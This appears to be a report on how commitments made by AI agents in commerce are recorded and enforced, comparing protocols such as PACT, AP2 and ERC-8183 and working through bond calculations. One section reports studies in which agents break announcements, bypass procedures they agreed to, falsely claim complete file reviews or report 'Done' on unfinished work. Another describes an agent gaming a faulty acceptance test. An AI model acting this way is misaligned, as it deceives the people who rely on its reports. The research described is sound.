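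Chopra and Singh also show how easily a template can create the wrong commitment. One of their faulty examples commits a merchant to deliver every possible item as soon as a customer pays. Another takes the item and the price from the customer's payment, so the merchant has to sell whatever the customer wants at whatever price she chooses. The one-dollar Chevrolet raised a similar problem. Chopra and Singh fix this by taking the item and price from an offer the merchant has recorded.

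The line on which an event appears also affects what the firm promises. If a quote alone creates the commitment, and the order and payment belong to the "detach" line, the quote is a standing offer that covers every order the customer places and pays for in time. A firm that meant to quote for cleaning one file could end up promising to clean ten files.

Events also need identifiers that connect them. If the firm logs that a file arrived but not which job it was for, no query can match the file to an acceptance. Chopra and Singh call such a commitment "vacuous". The query for work that is due always returns nothing, and the firm's staff might conclude that they have no work to do.

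Each party runs these queries on its own database, so they can get different answers. If the retailer logs the file as sent on Tuesday morning and the firm logs it as received on Tuesday evening, they will compute different deadlines. The parties need to agree on whose record of each event counts.

### Permissions and promises

Cupid tracks whether a debtor has performed, but a firm also needs to know who is supposed to do the work. The ODP enterprise language, an ISO standard for describing how people and software work together in organisations, represents this with tokens. Milosevic and Rabhi use its burden tokens to track who holds an obligation, and it also has permits for permissions and embargoes for prohibitions. ODP is the only established international standard among the approaches discussed here, but it is a language for describing systems, so two firms would still have to agree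 on a data format before one could send the other a burden token.

The record-cleaning job could involve all three tokens: a burden on the firm's agent to correct the addresses, a permit to open the retailer's database, and an embargo on sending the records to anyone else. Designers of formats for agents often fail to distinguish clearly between permits and burdens. A permission lets an agent act, and its principal can usually withdraw it for the future, whereas a promise requires a debtor to do something for a creditor, and the debtor usually cannot withdraw it alone. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the agent does nothing, since it can leave a permission unused without wronging anyone but breaks a promise if it never performs.

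A payment mandate permits an AI agent to buy something but does not oblige it to. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's published specification for purchases by AI agents, lets a user approve limits on a screen that ordinary code controls, and the agent can then shop within those limits. The example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets an agent pay one merchant up to $200 and expires after an hour. The agent uses it to pay $199 for a pair of gold sneakers, but the merchant would have had no complaint if the agent had bought nothing.

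A mandate that only sets limits is "open". Once the agent ties it to a particular purchase, it becomes "closed". The fields show how little it has to do with later performance:

- A closed payment mandate must contain its type, a hash of the checkout, the payee, the amount and the payment instrument. Its expiry time is optional.
- A closed checkout mandate must contain its type, the merchant's signed checkout and a hash of that checkout.
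- An open mandate can limit the merchants, items, amount, total budget, payment date and number of repeat purchases. Under the rules in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a merchant must treat any limit it does not understand as one that the purchase fails to meet.

The closest thing to a promise is the signed checkout inside the checkout mandate. In the example from AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the merchant signs the item, the price, "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns", but the checkout gives no delivery date. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which describes how to use mandates within a related shopping protocol, requires the buyer's platform to sign data that includes the merchant's signature. Together, the two signatures look much like an offer and its acceptance. However, the merchant can still reject the mandate, so the merchant's receipt marked "Success" is better evidence of a sale.

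### The contract object in PACT

PACT's Verifiable Task Contract comes much closer to recording a promise. Sharma published it on 27 July 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft labelled experimental, and the draft expires on 28 January 2027. No standards body has endorsed it. The contract is a JSON object with ten required fields.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `pact`, `type`, `id` | The protocol version, the kind of record and a unique identifier |
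| `parties` | Identifiers for the buyer and the seller |
| `task` | A hash of the task specification, and the deadline |
| `price` | The amount, the currency and the payment system |
| `verification` | The method of checking, a hash of the criteria and, optionally, an arbiter |
| `liability` | The seller's bond and, optionally, a parent contract or insurance |
| `challenge` | How long anyone has to dispute the work |
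| `signatures` | At least one from each party |

A contract is valid only if it has every required field and both parties' signatures, so even a clear agreement would be invalid if only the seller had signed it.

The task specification is a separate document that must describe the work in words, define the deliverable and contain the acceptance test. It may also list constraints such as confidentiality. The contract includes only a hash of this document, so each party has to check the document against the hash before signing and then keep a copy. If they later disagree about the terms, a document that matches the hash proves what they agreed. Even an extra space would change the hash, so PACT puts the JSON into a standard form before hashing it.

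The deadline has no antecedent. The specification can describe the retailer's file and include a sample, but it has no field for when the file must arrive. A retailer that sent its file on Thursday could still hold the firm to the Friday deadline unless the acceptance test accounted for a late file. PACT also depends on other formats that change. It mentions AP2's "Intent or Cart" mandates, but version 0.2 of AP2 defines only checkout and payment mandates.

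### Looser records and a payment program

JACS's *Commitment Schema* is part of a software project for signed documents between agents, and has no standing outside it. Of the schema's own fields, only a description and a status are required. The owner, terms, start and end dates, and a question to check completion are optional, as is co-signing by two agents. Having so few requirements makes it easy to record a promise during a conversation, but it also allows a record to pass validation without naming a creditor, as JACS's own example does.

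The example's description is "Deliver Q1 analytics report by March 15", and its deadline field contains midnight at the start of 15 March. A report delivered at noon that day would be on time according to the description but twelve hours late according to the field. The schema has no rule for which takes precedence.

A JACS commitment can be pending, active, completed, failed, renegotiated, disputed or revoked. Unlike in Cupid, somebody writes the status into the record. JACS keeps every earlier version of the record, so the retailer can see when the status changed to "completed", but not whether the file was any good.

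The *Agentic Commerce Protocol* (ERC-8183) specifies a program that holds a payment until someone approves the work. It is one of a series of common conventions that developers have proposed for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs such programs. Each job records a client, a provider, an evaluator, a text description, a budget, an expiry time and a status. For the cleaning job, the client could be the retailer, the provider the data firm, and the evaluator the address-checking service.

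| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The retailer has created the job | The retailer funds or rejects it |
| Funded | The program holds the price | The firm submits work, the evaluator rejects the job, or it expires |
| Submitted | The firm has submitted a reference to its work | The evaluator completes or rejects the job, or it expires |
| Completed | The firm has received the payment, minus any fees | Nothing |
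| Rejected | The retailer has its money back, if it had paid | Nothing |
| Expired | The retailer has its money back | Nothing |

A program can compute these states reliably, but they only show where the money is, not whether anyone kept a promise. A job can expire because the firm never started work, or because the firm delivered on time and the evaluator did nothing. The expiry time also doesn't work as a delivery deadline. If the parties set it to 17:00 on Friday and the firm delivers at 16:40, the evaluator has 20 minutes before anyone can trigger a refund. If they set it a week later to allow for checking, the program will accept a file that arrives the following Wednesday.

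A job's "Funded" status does not show that the provider agreed to do it. Ethereum's written specification lets the client choose the provider, set the price and lock up the money without the provider doing anything. The reference code, however, lets only the provider set the price. Developers who follow the specification could therefore disagree with those who copy the code about whether a funded job includes a promise.

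### Obligations inside one company

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, propose a common header for the obligations of agents that change engineering designs. The header contains an identity, the object concerned, its configuration, the scope, the provenance and a version. Each type of obligation adds its own fields. For instance, an obligation to change a part lists the effects the change must have, may have and must not have, and the features that must stay the same.

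The header has no separate fields for creditor or deadline, which makes sense because the framework only covers use within one company. The framework is a research design and is only partly implemented, but it is the most careful of these proposals about content. It also requires a schema check, which confirms that the fields exist and have the right types, and then a domain check, which tests whether their values make sense together.

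Numbers show why the domain check is useful. Wang and colleagues require every quantity to have a value, a unit and a kind. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives "100.50". A strict schema check would reject the example, while a lenient program might read it as a limit of about one dollar.

### The formats compared

| Element | PACT | JACS | ERC-8183 | AP2 mandates | Obligation header |
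|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Buyer and seller required | Owner optional | Client, provider and evaluator | Merchant, and a key for an agent acting alone | No separate field |
| Domain of effect | Its own rules, no field for law | None | The program's own rules | Its own verification rules | One company's rules |
| Scope and targets | Hash of a task specification | Free text, optional terms | Free text | Items, merchants and amounts | Object, configuration and scope |
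| Time bounds | Deadline required | Dates optional | Expiry, which governs refunds | Expiry of the permission, optional | None |
| Required capabilities | Optional name of a skill | None | None | None | Checked elsewhere in the framework |
| Evidence and audit | Method and criteria required | Completion question optional | The evaluator's decision | Signed receipts | Provenance, with criteria in some obligation types |

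None of the formats for dealings between firms requires the seller to show that it can do the work. Under PACT, the buyer ranks bids by price alone unless it has announced another basis, so an agent that underestimates the job is likely to bid too low and win. The winner is paid the second-lowest bid, which encourages honest pricing but does not make the bidders more capable. A field reading `"capable": true` would add little, because an overconfident agent would fill it in too. A reference to the result of a trial run would be much more useful.

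Release is another common omission. If the retailer closes its shops on Wednesday and no longer wants the records, it should be able to release the firm from its commitment. PACT's final record allows only four outcomes, "settled", "cured", "slashed" and "arbitrated", and none of them describes a release. In JACS, "revoked" means that the owner withdrew the commitment, which is close to the opposite. Under ERC-8183, the client cannot cancel a funded job, even if the provider agrees, unless the evaluator rejects it or the job expires. Ethereum suggests that rating systems treat a rejection as negative or neutral for the provider, so a release that both sides wanted could damage the firm's reputation. Chopra and Singh left cancellation and release out of Cupid for brevity, but they could add both as recorded events.

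The most serious gap is the lack of proof that the signer had authority. A valid signature in PACT shows that the holder of a party's key signed the contract. Sharma recommends, but does not require, that a buyer's agent also present a token showing whom it acts for. Sharma makes no such recommendation for the seller's agent, even though the seller promises the work. AP2 is far stricter, but its mandates cover only the authority to buy. Nothing in either format would show that Orders Assistant may promise 40,000 clean records on the data firm's behalf. However, AP2 lets developers define new types of mandate, so one for accepting orders seems feasible.

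### When the test and the description disagree

A task specification in PACT contains a description in words and an acceptance test. If they conflict, the test prevails. Sharma's reason is that payment depends on verification, so "the operative definition of completion is the one the verifier applies."

The rule has several advantages. A program can run a test but cannot judge whether work is "professional". Sellers can work out their costs from the test and the sample data, and a buyer cannot refuse to pay for good work by citing a vague phrase in the description. Because the buyer chooses the test, it seems fair for the buyer to bear the cost of a careless one.

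But suppose the retailer's file contains 3,000 wrong addresses, and the test counts any address not on the postal service's list as an error. The firm's agent replaces each wrong address with the most similar one on the list. The test then finds no errors, even though many of the new addresses belong to strangers. If a catalogue costs €2 to print and post, the retailer could waste up to €6,000 on its next mailing, five times the price of the job. It could not challenge the work under PACT, because a challenge to this kind of job has to show that the test fails when someone runs it again.

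The same problem affects promises that the test does not cover. The specification may prohibit the firm from sharing the records, but rerunning an address check will never reveal a leak.

The rule therefore works well for deciding when a program should release the money, but it should not also determine what the firm owes. A firm that knew the test was faulty and took advantage of it has not done what it promised, and a court could well agree. Pact, an unrelated draft format with a similar name, instead combines a list of acceptance criteria with a separate "context" field, which nobody tests directly but which helps to interpret the criteria. Using that field requires a human or artificial judge who can read it.

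Better tests would also help. Pact recommends criteria that are specific and observable, and gives "Client is happy" as a bad example. One of its good examples, "Final delivery within 7 days of project start", is still incomplete unless the parties define when the project starts. Wang and colleagues found that a list of mandatory checks in their own prototypes left out the width of a cooling channel, the dimension the agent was supposed to change. Their remedy is to have an authorised person identify the requirements before the work begins. An agent may propose further checks but may not remove any of those requirements. For the address job, that person should require that a correction not move a customer to a different building.

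### The record-cleaning commitment as JSON

This record includes that requirement and all six elements. The company names are invented and the hashes shortened. Standard JSON does not allow comments, so a program would have to remove the `//` comments before parsing the record.

```
{
  "type": "commitment",
  "id": "clean-2026-1207",
  "debtor": "Data Firm Inc.",            // owes the work
  "agent": "Orders Assistant",           // acts for the debtor
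  "authority": "sha256:9c41...",         // signed mandate: orders up to EUR 1,500
  "creditor": "Retailer Ltd",
  "domain": "Dutch law",
  "antecedent": {
    "event": "file_received",
    "file": "sha256:4b7e...",            // identifies the exact file
    "before": "2026-12-08T17:00:00Z"     // otherwise the commitment expires
  },
  "discharge_condition": {
    "deliver": "corrected copy of the file",
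    "records": 40000,                    // no deletions
    "max_address_errors": 199,
    "must_not": "move a customer to another building",
    "before": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z"     // exactly 17:00 is late
  },
  "capabilities": {
    "trial_run": "sha256:e205...",       // results for 100 records
    "budget_eur": 500                    // expected cost: 440
  },
  "evidence": {
    "arrival_times": "log that both parties can read",
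    "address_list": "postal list, December 2026",
    "errors_counted_by": "Checking Service Ltd",
    "moves_checked_by": "a person, on 200 random changes; none allowed",
    "effect_of_passing": "releases payment, waives nothing else"
  },
  "exits": {
    "release": "creditor only",
    "debtor_may_cancel": false
  },
  "signatures": ["debtor: ...", "creditor: ..."]
}
```

The record has no status field because a program can compute the status from the arrival of the two files, the results of the checks and any release, as in Cupid. The record also has no price, because the retailer's promise to pay €1,200 is a separate commitment with a different debtor. The two sides would write that commitment in a second record that refers to this one.

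Suppose the firm's agent sends back a version with four changed values:

```
{
  "debtor": "Orders Assistant",              // was Data Firm Inc.
  "antecedent": {
    "event": "debtor_confirms_capacity"      // was file_received
  },
  "discharge_condition": {
    "max_address_errors": 40000              // was 199
  },
  "evidence": {
    "errors_counted_by": "Data Firm Inc."    // was Checking Service Ltd
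  }
}
```

Every other field stays the same. If a schema requires text for the debtor, the event and the checker, and a whole number for the error limit, it accepts both this version and the original. Both parties could sign this version, and their signatures would be valid.

The revised version still fails as a commitment. The new antecedent alone defeats it, because the firm owes nothing until it chooses to confirm that it has capacity. That promises no more than "We'll clean your records if we feel like it." The debtor is now a role with no money and no legal personality, although a court might infer from the mandate that the firm was the real party. Under the new error limit, the firm could return the file unchanged and still pass the count. The last change, which lets the debtor check its own work, is less damaging because a promise can still bind on those terms, but it leaves the retailer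 without an independent count.

A domain check could catch all four changes before anyone signs. It would look up the debtor in a company register and reject any antecedent that the debtor alone controls. It would count the errors in the original file to confirm that the limit requires some improvement. It would also require the checker to be someone other than the debtor. But it could not determine whether a customer has "moved to another building" when the town has only renumbered her street. For questions like that, the record should name a person whose decision both sides will accept.

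## What makes the commitment hold

The data firm can sign a complete record, name a checker that both sides accept, and still deliver nothing on Friday. Being obliged to perform is different from being likely to perform. A disorganised firm that has signed a contract owes the work but may well not do it. A shop that opens at nine every morning will very probably do so tomorrow, though it has not promised anyone.

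Some writers on AI use "commitment" to mean the likelihood that an agent will act a certain way. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines an agent's commitment ability as, roughly, its ability to make others expect what it really intends to do. One of its examples is throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The other driver knows that the car won't swerve, but the driver who threw out the wheel has no obligation to him to keep going.

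### Whether an unenforceable promise binds

Hobbes wrote that "the bonds of words are too weak" to control people's ambition, greed and anger unless they fear some power that can punish them. Without such a power, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will do its part. The retailer would take this risk if it paid in advance, and the firm would take it if it cleaned the records before being paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, for Hobbes, people create a promise by choosing to transfer a right, but the promise gets its force from the fear of punishment. On this reading, a promise that nobody can enforce is still a promise, but the promisor has no obligation to keep it.

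The obligation arguably comes before the punishment, because it explains why the punishment is justified. Hart holds that the promise itself gives the party who receives it authority over what the promisor does. Suppose a marketplace takes €300 from a firm because the firm broke its promise, and another €300 a week later because of a software fault. The firm can demand only the second €300 back. The amounts are the same, so the difference must come from what the firm owed beforehand.

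Hobbes could answer that he was explaining why it is rational to keep a promise, and he was right that relying on an unenforceable one is risky. But the risk falls on the person relying on the promise and does not cancel what the promiser owes. A declaration that nobody can enforce can therefore still be morally binding. A firm, however, should advertise its agent's promises as "binding" only if customers have a remedy, because they will take the word to mean that they do.

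### Agents that could have kept their word

Some agents break promises that were impossible from the start. Several studies from 2026 instead tested agents that could have done what they said.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six one-shot games. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. A diner who announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one gains $3.80, because the other four pay most of the extra $6. The researchers told each model what it and the others had announced, and the model then chose in private.

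On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could profit without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could profit at the group's expense. Most models seldom acknowledged these departures in their written reasoning.

This is a poor estimate of how often agents break promises, because the researchers assigned the announcements, set no penalty for breaking them, and instructed the model to maximise its payout. By Austin's test, announcing what one will order is also closer to stating an intention than to promising. The study mainly shows that models give such announcements little weight when following their instructions means doing something else.

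A follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the agents choose their own announcements and play ten rounds in groups of five. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick in another. Where the rates were highest, over 90% of the breaches matched a plan the agent had written privately before its announcement, though those plans may not reflect what drove the choice. Some breaches hurt no one, since groups of Llama agents often announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one.

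Mixed groups did worse. In the diners' game, a single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent seemed to treat the Claude agents' announcements as commitments, though the Claude agents did not. A purchasing agent that relies on whatever suppliers' agents announce could lose money in the same way.

An agent that accepts an instruction comes closer to making a real promise. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to check 50 files one at a time, although they also had a tool for processing files in a batch. Under the plainest wording, no model followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions and bypassed it each time. The table shows how often each model complied under three other wordings, from most to least compliant.

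| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The complete failure under the plainest wording, which Shin summarises as "check these files", may partly reflect a weak instruction. Compliance also varied by task. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. Removing the batch tool raised compliance with the file procedure from 0% to 74.7%.

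Shin argues that this gap is inevitable when training rewards only what a model writes. Shin shows that such training gives a model no reason to follow the procedure, but not that the model must ignore it. The many high scores in the table are evidence that the gap is not inevitable. By late 2026, these models were also well behind the best available.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it.

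Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. These rates are not reliable estimates for ordinary jobs. The study used only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and a language model classified the reports.

Similar failures occur in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done." It had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the customer's request was unfinished. If a payment system relies on the seller's agent to report completion, a message like that could release the money.

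### How PACT settles a contract

Agents keep their word more often when they lose something by breaking it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. On a scale from 0% (everyone exploits) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7% without any mechanism to encourage cooperation. Showing them their partners' past behaviour raised this to between 23% and 32%, and playing repeatedly with the same partner raised it to 59%. Contracts with automatic payments between players raised it the most, to 80%. But the games recorded every action perfectly, and real contracts cannot rely on such records.

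PACT combines several mechanisms of this kind. As Sharma specifies it, settlement of the record-cleaning job would work as follows:

1. The retailer locks the €1,200 price with a "facilitator", a service that moves money strictly according to the contract. The firm posts a bond.
2. The firm delivers the file. The facilitator should release the payment immediately, without waiting for anyone to check the work.
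3. A challenge period begins. Anyone may submit proof of a breach, such as a rerun of the acceptance test that fails. The challenger must also put up a stake, which it loses if the challenge fails.
4. If the proof is valid, the facilitator takes the firm's bond and reverses any payment that the firm has not yet spent.
5. Once the challenge period has expired, the facilitator closes the escrow and both sides sign a record of the outcome.

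Step 4 protects the retailer less than it seems to. A firm that moves the €1,200 elsewhere within an hour may keep it. The bond deters cheating but does little to compensate the retailer, who doesn't receive it. A successful challenger gets its documented costs and a small bounty, which Sharma caps partly to discourage people from staging challenges for the money. The rest goes to a neutral recipient.

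### What each mechanism assumes about evidence

| Mechanism | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Holds the price until some event releases it | Someone can tell, and will honestly report, whether the event has happened |
| Forfeitable bond | Takes a deposit from a debtor that breaks its promise | Proof of a breach is likely, and false proof is rare |
| Challenge period | Treats the work as good unless someone objects in time | Someone checks, and the defect is visible before the period ends |
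| Arbitration | Lets a person or panel decide disputes | The panel gets the right question and the relevant records |
| Reputation | Shows future customers how earlier contracts ended | The recorded outcomes are accurate, and the debtor cannot easily change its name |
| Operator liability | Lets the creditor sue the firm behind the agent | The records identify the firm and would satisfy a court |

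Escrow can fail if one side controls the release. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decentralised systems for trade between agents, points out that ERC-8183 allows an evaluator to put up no deposit, in which case it risks losing only future work. If that work is worth €50, a bribe of slightly more than €50 could be enough to get the whole €1,200 released.

The survey's alternative is a randomly chosen committee whose members all post bonds. Suppose release requires three approvals, each bond is €600, and a member who gives a false approval has an 80% chance of losing the bond. The bribes would then have to total at least 3 × 0.8 × €600 = €1,440, which is more than the price.

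A challenge period does nothing if nobody looks at the work. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) calculates when an outsider would find it worth challenging a claim. The outsider's chance of winning must exceed

(γ + c/b) / (1 + γ)

where b is the bond behind the claim, c is the cost of inspecting the work, and γ is the challenger's own deposit as a fraction of b. In this scheme, a successful challenger wins the whole bond. If both deposits are €300 and a sample check costs €10, the outsider needs a chance of about 52%. If only a full check costing €400 would reveal the problem, the formula gives 117%, so no outsider would check for the money. The retailer might still check because it needs correct addresses.

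Some defects, such as a leak of customer records, may surface only after the period ends. Under the proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the seller's reputation score would still fall at that point, but the bond could no longer be claimed.

Arbitration can handle questions that no program can test. *Accord* (2026) gives the example of a client who says a freelance developer never delivered, with 2,000 digital dollars held in escrow. Two of the three jurors side with the client, and if nobody appeals within 72 hours, the escrow program refunds the money. The design is safe only for disputes worth less than it would cost to bribe the jurors or buy control of the jury. It also requires whoever files the dispute to ask the right question. A jury asked "Did the file arrive?" would decide for the data firm even if every address in it was wrong.

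PACT builds reputation only from settled contracts, so a firm that wants a false history has to post bonds and pay fees on real contracts. But a bad job that nobody challenged in time would look like a good one.

Operator liability needs no special software, because the retailer can usually sue the data firm. Nobody can sue the agent itself, so *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a program holding the money must take the place of a court. A stronger argument for escrow is that suing a firm in another country over €1,200 may cost the retailer more than it could recover. The firm may also be unable to pass its loss on to the company that supplied the model. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions.

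### How large the bond has to be

Suppose the data firm could save €250 by skipping most of its address checks, and there is an 80% chance that somebody would then prove the breach. With a €300 bond, the firm's expected loss from cheating is 0.8 × €300 = €240, so cheating would leave it €10 better off on average.

If cheating saves an amount G and the chance of proof is p, a bond B makes cheating unprofitable only if

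p × B > G, which means B > G / p

In this case the bond must exceed €250 / 0.8 = €312.50. A bond of 10% of the price would be €120, which is far too small.

If the firm would also have to return the €1,200 price, it stands to lose €1,500. Its expected loss is then 0.8 × €1,500 = €1,200, nearly five times what it saves. The table shows what happens when proof is less likely.

| Chance of proof | Bond must exceed, if the firm keeps the price | Expected loss with a €300 bond | Expected loss with a €300 bond and the price returned |
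|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €312.50 | €240 | €1,200 |
| 50% | €500 | €150 | €750 |
| 20% | €1,250 | €60 | €300 |
| 10% | €2,500 | €30 | €150 |

Even with the price at stake, cheating is profitable if the chance of proof is below one in six. Under PACT, a firm that spends the payment quickly may face only the smaller losses in the third column. The retailer could insist that the payment stay in escrow until the challenge period ends, but an honest firm would then have to wait for its money.

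Work by Hua and colleagues gives some idea of how often broken commitments can be detected. In their system, a company deposits money behind specific promises about its agent, such as that it will email only people on a list. A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim. The company then has three days to supply the agent's records and loses the claim if it doesn't, so it gains nothing by hiding them. In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained them. Adding clearer records of what users had authorised raised this to 79.8%.

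If those rates applied to the cleaning job, better records would cut the minimum bond from about €393 to €313. But those rates are averages of widely varying results. In simulated customer service, the system caught only about 18% of violating runs with ordinary records, which would require a bond of almost €1,400. With better records it caught about 60%, so a bond of €417 would be enough.

False alarms also raise the minimum bond, because they make honest work less rewarding. The system wrongly reported violations in about 7% of clean runs. If an honest firm had a 7% chance of losing its bond, the bond would have to exceed €250 / (0.8 − 0.07), or about €342. A firm that values its reputation needs a smaller bond. Ignoring false alarms, the €120 bond would be just enough if a proven breach also cost the firm €200 in future profit.

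All these figures depend on somebody weighing the costs. The model loses nothing when the firm forfeits its bond, and the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested left files unread though nobody had offered them anything to do so. The bond therefore has to give the firm a reason to check its agent's output before delivery.

A bond that deters the firm from skipping checks may not deter it from dropping the job. Suppose another customer offers a job on Wednesday that would earn the firm €1,000 more and leave no time for the retailer's records. Even if the firm were certain to lose a €320 bond, it would come out €680 ahead. But unless the contract lets the firm withdraw by forfeiting its bond, it would still owe the retailer the work or compensation for the retailer's loss. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that one must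 pay damages for breaking it. On that view, the firm may treat the bond as the price of leaving, although the retailer agreed to buy clean records rather than a chance that the firm would be fined.
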